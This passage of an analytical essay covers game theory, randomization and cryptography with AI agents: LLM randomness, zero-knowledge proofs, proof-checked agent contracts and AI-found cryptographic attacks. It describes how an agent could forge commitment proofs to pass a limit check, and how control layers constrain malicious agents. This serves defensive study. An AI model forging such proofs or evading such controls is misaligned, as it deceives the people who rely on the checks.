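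Timing can also reveal a strategy. If the evader needs an extra ten minutes to prepare for the Left road, a pursuer who can see when the evader sets out can guard the correct road every day. The evader's average then falls to 0, however good its generator is. The evader can protect itself by leaving at the same time whichever road it takes.

### How well language models randomize

A language model chooses each word at random, but the probabilities come from its training and may be far from those a game requires, so it may need another source of randomness. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 distributions. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its numbers from correct ones. When the models gave one number per request, 10 of the 11 failed for every distribution. When they gave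 all 1,000 in one answer, the median model passed for 7 percent of the distributions and the best for 40 percent.

An opponent can exploit these failures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three of Google's Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. They asked each model 1,024 times and calculated how often an attacker would succeed by always targeting the server that model guarded least often. The attacker would succeed 96.6 percent of the time against one model and 99.9 percent against the other two, compared with 75 percent against a uniformly random guard.

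Gu and colleagues also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant may make this worse, which fits the results of West and Potts. When they asked for a random digit, the raw version of one small model gave each digit a probability between 5 and 14 percent, while the assistant version gave one digit a probability of 66 percent.

Without a tool, a model can do better if it first writes a random-looking string and then calculates its choice from that string. *String Seed of Thought* describes how models do this, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Small biases in many characters tend to cancel out in the sum. With this method, the model in the rock-paper-scissors matches described earlier scored close to zero on average against ten strong bots. The method can fail if the model uses only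 the first character, or if it is too weak to do the arithmetic.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also repeat patterns in their strings, which biases the resulting choices, and proposes a method that uses two strings. It objects that a model that calls an outside random number generator has only learned the vocabulary of probability. That may matter to someone studying what models understand, but a player only needs to be unpredictable to its opponent. Neither string method has a guarantee of unpredictability like that of a pseudorandom generator. The bots in *String Seed of Thought* looked for patterns in past moves. An opponent with a copy of the model and time to study the strings it tends to write would be much harder to fool.

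Outside tools work well if their seeds are sound. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to make random choices, but the results became deterministic, probably because the software started every run with the same seed. The choices became more reliable when the models were told to set a new seed, for instance from the current time, although one model did not always do so. But a seed based on the time can be easy to guess. If the clock counts in microseconds, an opponent who knows the second in which the program started has only about a million seeds to try.

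A model must also decide to use the tool. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had five models play a game in which each side races seven horses, one per round. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. In every round, the software privately offered each model a random choice. The weaker models mostly ignored these offers. The stronger ones used them more when the instructions explained that random play was an equilibrium, but ignored them against weak opponents, whose habits they could exploit. Yang ran only ten tournaments for each pair of models, so the individual comparisons are uncertain.

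Foster separated the choice of a mixture from the ability to carry it out. In one experiment, six models played matching pennies. As the first player, a model could win 2, 4 or 8 times the basic prize by matching on one of its two options. In equilibrium it should still choose each option half the time, because its mixture has to make the other player's two options equally good, and the other player's prizes had not changed. But when the large prize was 8 times the basic one, each of the six models chose the option with the large prize in at least 95 percent of its replies. People in an earlier experiment did so 96 percent of the time.

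Foster read a sample of 68 replies, and in at least 48 of them the model worked out the equilibrium mixture but still argued for a single move. Overall frequencies could also be misleading. With the smallest prize, one model chose each option exactly half the time, but only because it picked the first option listed in all 1,440 replies and Foster had varied the order.

Foster then offered the models a random number tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and GPT-6 Luna in most. An opponent who had studied these two models' earlier choices gained no clear advantage. Against the other four models, such an opponent earned about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium. Gemma 4, for example, used the tool in 98 percent of decisions with the smallest prize but only 7 percent with the larger ones. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used it in 94 percent of decisions with the larger prizes,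 but still chose the wrong mixture as the second player.

Foster suggests that users who know the right mixture should specify it and supply the tool, and that other users should check how often a model makes each choice before relying on it. These checks matter more when many people use the same model, because an opponent who learns its patterns by playing against one user may be able to exploit the others.

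## View four: the same methods let rivals reveal what they choose

On the fourth view, the hard problems that hide a player's secrets also let the player prove selected facts about them. The other three views assume that a player wants to stay hidden, but in many conflicts both sides would gain if each could see part of what the other knows. Because a player can choose what an opponent learns, strategic opacity need not lead to conflict.

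### Why rivals fight when both would rather settle

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what stops rational leaders from finding it. Suppose two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

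Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds, so a disagreement means at least one side knows something the other does not. They could tell each other what they know, but each wants more of the $100 and so has a reason to exaggerate. If a state demanded less whenever its rival said it would fight, every rival would say so, and the statement would carry no information. Leaders are more believable if they do something a less determined state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops, but this can make war more likely.

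Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Even so, if private information helps make war possible, a safe way to share it should prevent some wars. Japan would have needed to prove that its army was strong without revealing its plans.

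### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A protocol by Claus Schnorr lets Alice prove to Bob that she knows a secret number x. Everyone knows that 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Alice's secret is 7, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can find x by trial.)

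1. Alice picks a random number w, say 3, and sends Bob a = 2³ = 8.
2. Bob sends back a random challenge e, say 4.
3. Alice computes w + ex = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so she subtracts 22 and sends z = 9.
4. Bob checks that 2ᶻ and a × 13ᵉ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Here both leave 6.

Suppose Alice could answer two different challenges, e and e′, after sending the same a. The difference between her answers would be (e − e′)x, from which she could easily work out x. So someone who does not know x can prepare for at most one challenge. This example has 11 possible challenges, so a bluff works one time in 11. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

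Bob learns nothing about x because he could have written the conversation himself. He could pick z and e first, then calculate the a that makes the check succeed. If he picks his challenges at random, the real conversation looks exactly like one he made up. Under the general definition in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026), every efficient verifier must have an efficient simulator that sees only the statement and produces conversations computationally indistinguishable from real ones.

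Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement in NP, meaning any statement whose evidence an efficient algorithm can check. These proofs require only commitments, which can be built from one-way functions. A state could therefore commit to the number of missiles it owns and prove that the number is at least 100 without revealing it.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that lets an AI agent prove, for example, that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The agent commits to the amount in a form that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers, so anyone can turn it into a commitment to the limit minus the amount without learning the amount. The agent then proves that this hidden difference is a whole number between 0 and 2³², which would be false if the order were over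 the limit. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Rivals may also want to coordinate their moves while each keeps something hidden from the other. In the game of Chicken, Alice and Bob drive towards each other, and each can give way or dare. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob gives way | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
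| Alice dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one kind of Nash equilibrium, one of them dares and the other gives way. In another, both choose at random with equal odds and average 2.5 each. If they use a public coin flip to decide who dares, they average 3 each.

They can do better with a trusted mediator. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which they do not both dare, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own move. If both obey, each averages (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3. Neither has a reason to disobey:

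- A player told to dare knows that the other was told to give way, so obeying earns 5, the highest payoff in the game.
- A player told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction. Obeying earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and daring earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so there is nothing to gain.

The scheme fails if Bob can read Alice's instruction. When the mediator tells both to give way, Bob will dare and earn 5 instead of 4. His average rises to 11/3, and Alice's falls to 7/3. Alice can't fix this by disobeying, because Bob now dares whenever she is told to give way. She would have been better off with the public coin flip. If each could read the other's instruction but believed the other couldn't read theirs, they would crash every time the mediator told both to give way.

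Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, replace the mediator with *secure computation*, in which players compute something together and each learns only their own part of the result. Their protocol uses an encryption scheme that lets anyone turn an encrypted message into a fresh encryption of the same message without reading it. In Chicken it works like this:

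1. Alice lists the three pairs of instructions in random order, encrypts each instruction separately with her own key, and sends the list to Bob.
2. Bob picks a pair at random, makes a fresh encryption of Alice's instruction from that pair, and returns it.
3. Alice decrypts it and learns her move. Because the encryption is fresh, she can't tell which pair it came from.
4. Alice reveals all three of Bob's instructions, in the order she sent them, and Bob reads the one in the pair he picked.

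Two of Bob's three instructions are "give way", so if he has picked one of those, he can't tell whether Alice's matching instruction was to give way or to dare. To prevent cheating, Alice proves in zero knowledge that she encrypted the agreed list, and Bob proves that what he returned came from it.

If a player who dislikes an instruction quits halfway, the other player punishes them by daring, which leaves the quitter with at most 1. Even the worse instruction is worth 2.5, so a player would do worse by quitting. Dodis and colleagues prove that efficient players can match the payoffs of any such mediator in any two-player game, if secure two-party computation is possible. Players with unlimited computation cannot in general, because Imre Bárány had shown that two such players, however long they talk, can only average between the game's Nash equilibria. In Chicken that means at most 3 each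 if they share equally, so the extra third of a point comes entirely from limits on what the players can compute.

### What talk cannot achieve

Game theorists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, shows that a cheap-talk protocol cannot always replace a mediator unless the players rely on empty threats. The punishment for quitting is credible if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game, since the punisher then has no reason to back out. Such a punishment deters quitting only if each instruction gives the player who receives it an expected payoff at least as high as in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken meets this condition because the lowest expected payoff after any instruction is 2.5, while the worst equilibrium gives 1. Other games do not meet it,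 including some in which both players would prefer the mediated outcome to any Nash equilibrium.

In those games, a player with a bad instruction can show the other player their entire record of the protocol. The other player then knows the instruction, so the two can no longer coordinate through it. They can settle only on a Nash equilibrium or a lottery between several, and none of these is worse for the player than the worst equilibrium. Releasing both instructions a little at a time does not prevent this, because the player can still reveal the record after the protocol ends.

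The same work shows that some payoffs require stronger assumptions than others. One-way functions are enough for a fair public lottery between Nash equilibria, such as the coin flip that earned Alice and Bob 3 each. But in a version of Chicken with payoffs of 15, 6, 21 and 0 instead of 4, 1, 5 and 0, the players can secure the mediator's average of 14 each only if *oblivious transfer* is possible. In one form of oblivious transfer, a bit arrives half the time and the sender doesn't learn whether it did. Like public-key encryption, oblivious transfer seems to need more than a one-way function, so in Minicrypt Alice and Bob could probably flip a coin by telephone but not replace the mediator.

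Players can sometimes do even better if they can't read their own moves. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock, paper, scissors, where the winner earns 3, the loser earns 0, and a tie earns each of them 2. They would like to tie every time. A mediator could pick a move at random and tell it to both, but then each would switch to the move that beats it. Hubáček and Park solve this kind of problem in *Cryptographically Blinded Games* by encrypting the moves. Each player receives a move they can't read and submits it still encrypted. A player who chose their own move instead would average (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 5/3, because the opponent's move is equally likely to be any of the three. Submitting the encrypted move earns 2, so both players do that.

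Hubáček and Park prove that efficient players can achieve this in general, and that without computational assumptions it requires at least four players. The game must accept encrypted moves, and something must decrypt them in a way that everyone can check. This is easy to arrange for bids in an online auction but harder for military orders, because few generals would carry out an order they couldn't read. Players must also be unable to alter an encrypted move without reading it, for instance by turning each move into the one that beats it.

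### Revealing a secret on condition

Proving a strength may be dangerous if the same evidence also reveals a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second also has a weak point, which could be in either of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 1 from a sneak attack that hits the weak point and lose 2 from one that misses. With even odds it expects to lose 0.5, so it won't attack. But inspectors who come to assess the army will also learn where the weak point is.

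If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it will offer too little territory. A strong second country will then refuse and fight. It could have proved its strength, but it did not want inspectors to find the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player hand over its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other players' devices before it acts. The device determines how the player acts and whether its private information is disclosed. The second country can use a device that shows its secrets only to a device that will offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that the devices disclose only true information, that they control the players' actions, and that all players can see a shared random signal. They prove that the equilibria of this game include every achievable outcome that gives each player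 at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it. Many of these outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

Programs that examine each other could go on forever, because each needs to know what the other will do. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program cooperates without checking with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other programs. The shared signal makes all copies of the program stop checking at the same point, so the simulations end. A player who uses a different program can exploit the unchecked cooperation, but gains at most

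u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 percent, this is about 2 percent of u.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution can meet. A player has to show that the program it shared is the one that will act, and sharing the program may give away the secrets inside it. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other's code but send out only their decisions and whatever the devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. Agents from different developers might also be unable to read each other's commitments, especially if these exist only as patterns in a neural network. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

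### What AI agents can prove about themselves

Some recent systems address how to show which program will act. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes how an agent can commit to a program and later prove that it ran that program, without revealing the code. This is much harder when the program is a large neural network. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkLLM was the first system to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a particular output, and that another system, Kaizen, can prove that a network was trained as claimed. *The Agent Economy* (2026) lists as open problems how to make such proofs efficient for large models and how to update them when a developer retrains a model.

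Proofs that take less computation may show less than they seem to. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a service reruns the declared model on the same input, and the agent proves in under a second that its original output was similar enough to the new one. This proves only that the agent holds two similar texts. The verifier must trust the service to have produced one of them with the declared model.

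Proofs about a model's past outputs are also weak evidence of what its owner will do next. Suppose a state proves to a rival that its military AI is a particular program, and that this program chose not to attack in 1,000 simulated crises. The state could still replace the program the following day.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, deal with this by controlling an agent's actions instead of examining its code. Two parties agree on a formal contract, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof is wrong. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. The Airlock rejects the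 agent's attempt to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating.

The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing why the agent wanted that hotel, and it applies even to a malicious agent that is much cleverer than the people who wrote the contract. However, the parties still have to choose the right terms and trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the contract's model of what each tool does. The Airlock also controls only actions that must pass through it. It can stop a travel agent from spending money held in escrow without permission, but it can't stop an army from crossing a border, because the army doesn't need a rival's software to do that.

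### Resolve, records and the pressure to disclose

Fearon's private information includes both military strength and *resolve*, which is how much a state would be willing to lose over an issue. A state can count its missiles and commit to the number, but it has no equivalent record of its resolve, so it can't use a zero-knowledge proof to show it. The 1914 crisis that Fearon discusses was largely a problem of resolve, since German leaders misjudged whether Russia and Britain were willing to fight.

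Rivals who knew everything about each other might still go to war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Each knows this about the other, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Fearon treats such *commitment problems* as a separate cause of war from private information. They can also arise when one state is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both causes create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, but that commitment problems are more important. If so, the fourth view's methods would help least with the main cause of war, unless the rivals can also build something like the Airlock around their weapons.

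If the relevant facts are in records, the records must be genuine. A proof can show that a committed number passes a test, but not that the number is true, a problem Gopalakrishna calls the *source-integrity gap*. A state with 40 missiles could commit to 500 and then correctly prove that 500 is at least 100. Gopalakrishna's remedy is to combine the proof with a signed statement from secure hardware that a particular program read the number from its source. The prototype used a mock authority to sign these statements. Between rival states, somebody would still have to check that the database matched the missiles. That probably means sending inspectors, who would learn whatever they saw on site even if cryptography limited what they could report.

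The fourth view also claims that players can choose what to reveal, but they may lose that choice once proof is easy. Suppose ten states have strengths from 1 to 10, and each wants rivals to think it strong. If none of them proves anything, rivals assume an average strength of 5.5, so every state with a strength of 6 or more gains by proving it. The average among the silent states then drops to 3, so those with 4 or 5 also want to prove their strength. This continues until only the weakest state has nothing to gain. Economists call this *unraveling*. It would remove one cause of war, but the weaker states would lose the protection of hiding their strength. As the weak-point example shows, unraveling can stop early if proving strength would also reveal something harmful. Zero-knowledge proofs make an early stop less likely because they can leave out the harmful part.

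### Who gains when one side can break the protocol

Proofs and joint protocols rely on hard problems, unlike a hidden coin flip. A player who can solve those problems may be able to read secrets or forge proofs.

In the Chicken protocol, Bob receives Alice's encrypted instructions. If he can break the encryption, he gains the 1/3 of a point calculated earlier and Alice loses a full point. Alice gets back only a fresh encryption of her own instruction, which looks the same whichever pair Bob chose, so however much computation she has, she can't learn more about his move than her own instruction implies. The weaker reasoner should therefore take Bob's role. It must also insist that Alice's proof about the list be sound even against a prover with unlimited computation. Otherwise Alice could mark her two copies of "give way" differently and learn which pair Bob picked from the copy he returned.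 Blinded games offer less protection. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player who could decrypt the sealed move would earn 3 every round and leave the other with nothing.

Proofs about hidden numbers can fail in the other direction. Gopalakrishna's system commits to a number v with

C = vG + rH

where r is random and G and H are public values. Every possible v fits C with some r, so C hides v from everyone, even a verifier with unlimited computation. But suppose the prover can solve the discrete logarithm problem and finds a k such that H = kG. Then C equals (v + kr)G, and the prover can open it as any other number v′ by using

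r′ = r + (v − v′)/k

An agent with this ability could commit to an order far over the limit and still pass the check. The verifier would be worse off than with no proof at all. A verifier who trusts the forged proof may not prepare for the worst, as they could if they knew they couldn't see their rival's strength.

The players can avoid this by choosing which half of the guarantee, soundness or secrecy, is unconditional, as they can with the two halves of a simple commitment. A stronger prover should use a proof that nobody can fake, such as the kind Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson built, while a weaker prover should use one that reveals nothing even to a verifier with unlimited computing power. Gopalakrishna's system makes secrecy unconditional for every agent, so its proofs protect a weak agent's secrets well but are least trustworthy when they come from the strongest agent.

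## Which hardness assumptions AI systems have weakened

In the second half of 2026, AI systems began to find faster attacks on schemes and problems that human experts had studied for years, as the second view would predict. But the first view requires only that some problems stay hard, so it matters which ones the attacks weakened, and at what size.

An *asymptotic* failure occurs when someone finds an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with n than people believed possible, even if it is no faster at any key length in use. A *concrete* failure lowers the number of operations needed to break a scheme at a fixed key length, which is the measure of its *concrete security*. In a *design* failure, the underlying problem is as hard as ever, but a mistake in the scheme lets an attacker avoid solving it.

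### HAWK and seven-round AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model not on general release, found with little human help. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove that they wrote a message. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. A group of Claude agents found, developed and checked a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on project management.

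For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers had published this version as a challenge for attackers, not for real use. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but the attack roughly halves their strength in bits, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection.

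Longer keys would remove most of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) judged that HAWK would very probably not become a standard. He was more troubled that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The attack therefore supports the second view's claim that human failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

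Odd's secrecy doesn't depend on HAWK. Breaking a signature scheme would let someone forge a signed promise to finish a coin-flipping protocol, but not read a commitment or predict a generator's output. HAWK also relies on an unusual problem, finding the hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another, and Anthropic reports that the attack does not extend to the other candidates.

The second attack is on a cipher that Odd might actually use, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning that both sides share the same key, and it serves in practice as a pseudorandom function. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles its input in 10 rounds. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude's attack works on a seven-round version and is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier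 one. It cost about $100,000.

Green points out that this attack still needs 2⁸⁹ operations, and that the attacker must first obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that transmitting that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. To use this attack against Odd, Even would have to see that many outputs of Odd's function on inputs Even chose, and the attack would work only if Odd had left out three rounds.

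Anthropic also reported preliminary attacks on two other weakened ciphers:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Full cipher | Earlier cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | about 2⁹⁷ to 2⁹⁹ operations | 2⁸⁹ operations |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | 2⁸⁶ operations and 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | under an hour on a desktop computer, with fewer than 2³⁰ messages |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | 2⁹⁰ decryptions and over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | practical to run |

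(The earlier figure for AES follows from the new attack's complexity and the reported speed-up.) The LEA result is the most dramatic because it made an impossible attack easy, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack breaks. Anthropic found improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

Claude nearly missed the AES attack. Its first runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas worth publishing, it found the main idea within days. A model may therefore fail to break a cipher because it stopped searching early, so how strongly such a failure supports the first view depends on how hard the model tried.

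Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and Green calls verification the new bottleneck. Slow verification would do little to protect Odd, because an attack that is practical to run is also easy to check. Even could test a method of predicting Odd's coins by checking whether its predictions were correct.

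### Larger factoring records

RSA, the oldest widely used public-key system, is insecure if an attacker can factor the product of two large primes. RSA challenge numbers are such products, published to test factoring methods. The largest one publicly factored was 829 bits long from 2020 until September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

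These records came from better engineering rather than a better factoring algorithm. The fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. By the usual estimate, it needs about seven times as much work for an 896-bit number as for an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and Weis considers keys of that size vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. Longer keys are still a good defence, because a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit one.

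The product of the two primes in Blum's telephone coin flip is only about 530 bits long, so Alice could now factor it and change her answer after hearing Bob's guess.

### Faster algorithms for impossibly large inputs

In October, AI systems refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a conjecture about a much broader class of problems. ETH concerns *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c. ETH held that c could not be reduced below some positive limit.

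OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms have running times whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and both count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

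However, OpenAI's algorithm saves work only on enormous inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the version in the main text is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. A second version, in an appendix, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input on which either version would help. Computer scientists call such an algorithm a *galactic algorithm*.

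The refutation also does not change the definitions behind the first view. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power n/log n steps would refute ETH, but cryptographers would not call it efficient, because its running time grows faster than any polynomial. One-way functions can therefore exist even though ETH is false.

A practical version of such an algorithm still might not help Even find Odd's seed. To write the search for a 128-bit seed as a 3-SAT problem, Even would need variables for the generator's intermediate steps as well as for the seed. If this took 10,000 variables, an algorithm that solves n-variable problems in 2^(n/50) steps would need 2²⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every seed.

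The refutation is more damaging to arguments that assume exponential hardness, where each extra bit multiplies the opponent's work by a fixed factor. Budinich and Fortnow's method for a player with more computing power than its opponent needs roughly this assumption. The refutation does not rule out their method, because the hard problem does not have to be 3-SAT.

The next asymptotic result concerned cryptography directly. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice problems. One gives a quantum algorithm for problems on *module lattices*, whose repeating algebraic structure allows shorter keys and faster calculations. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signatures, use these lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now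 protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

A panel of cryptographers had two weeks to examine the results before publication. As the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the attack takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring polynomial factors, the running time is

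n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n measures the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. At the smallest sizes of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would cost far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Earlier attacks, already far out of reach, cost much less. The standards also gain strength by raising k while keeping n at 256, whereas the attack's advantage appears as n grows.

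The formula for the running time still gives some reason for concern. If poly(k) were 1, n^(log n) would be only 2⁶⁴ at n = 256, with base-2 logarithms. The actual running time is enormous because of the factors in the exponent, which later researchers may be able to reduce. The review group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will threaten the standards at the sizes people use. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. The refutation therefore had consequences for cryptography within weeks, though none are known to be practical.

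The same papers also provide evidence for the first view. Martin reports that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic found no faster way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and no faster quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices. The review group considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers. It has also asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one, which would make such evidence easier to weigh.

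Ann and Ben, who need to agree on a seed while Cal listens, could use ML-KEM. To guard against a better attack, they could combine ML-KEM with a scheme based on a different problem, as the review group recommends. Odd doesn't need to rely on a lattice problem, because an ordinary cipher can generate the moves.

### Constructions that failed while their problems stayed hard

An attacker can break a scheme without solving the hard problem it is supposed to rely on if its security doesn't depend on that problem. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher without a doctorate in mathematics or cryptography, used AI to look for such mistakes in published papers. He did some of this work with Bartosz Naskrecki of Adam Mickiewicz University. They let models generate ideas freely and tested each one instead of trusting it.

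Olejnik's *AI grinding* describes a failure directly relevant to Odd, in which a sender can open the same commitment to any message. The commitment scheme is based on a lattice problem called Ring-LWR, but the receiver's check does not rule out a degenerate case where the equation holds for every message. A sender who knew this could wait for the other player's call and then reveal whichever choice won. The lattice problem offers no protection because the sender never has to solve it. A player could also use the flaw to prove false statements in proof systems that rely on the commitment.

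In *Key Recovery from Residue-Confined Errors in the Pradhan CRT-RLWE Construction*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) examined a scheme for computing on encrypted data. For some settings that the scheme's stated conditions allow, anyone can read a message without the secret key. The attacker's advantage in guessing which of two messages a ciphertext contains is 1/2, the largest possible. In the usual case, a single calculation recovers the secret key from the public key. A journal had published the scheme in August 2026, three months after submission, and Olejnik found the problem on the first day of examining it.

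That scheme came with an argument that breaking it would be at least as hard as solving Ring-LWE, a well-studied lattice problem. Olejnik and Naskrecki show that the argument fails because one of its steps changes the random errors that Ring-LWE relies on. This weakens one of the first view's replies, that an explicit reduction confines the danger to a few heavily studied problems. The reply holds only if the reduction is correct and covers the scheme people use. Green notes that computer-checked proofs can help, but that experts must still check that the formal statement is the right one.

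*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a larger test that academic researchers built with Anthropic, showed a similar pattern. It includes 142 algorithms for which its creators found almost no published practical attacks. In the results that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, models broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, and between 24 and 61 across scaled-down versions. Most of the full-strength successes exploited a mistake in the specification or the code. The published security proof for one encryption scheme, KINDI, contained an error that apparently nobody had noticed. All five models broke another scheme, LIMA, with an attack that didn't depend on how hard its lattice problem is.

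These failures are a reason to prefer old, simple constructions to clever new ones. Naor's commitment needs only a pseudorandom generator and a random string, and its binding proof works by counting pairs of seeds, which leaves little room for such a mistake.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, notes that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. In a statement with two other government bodies, the NSA said that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

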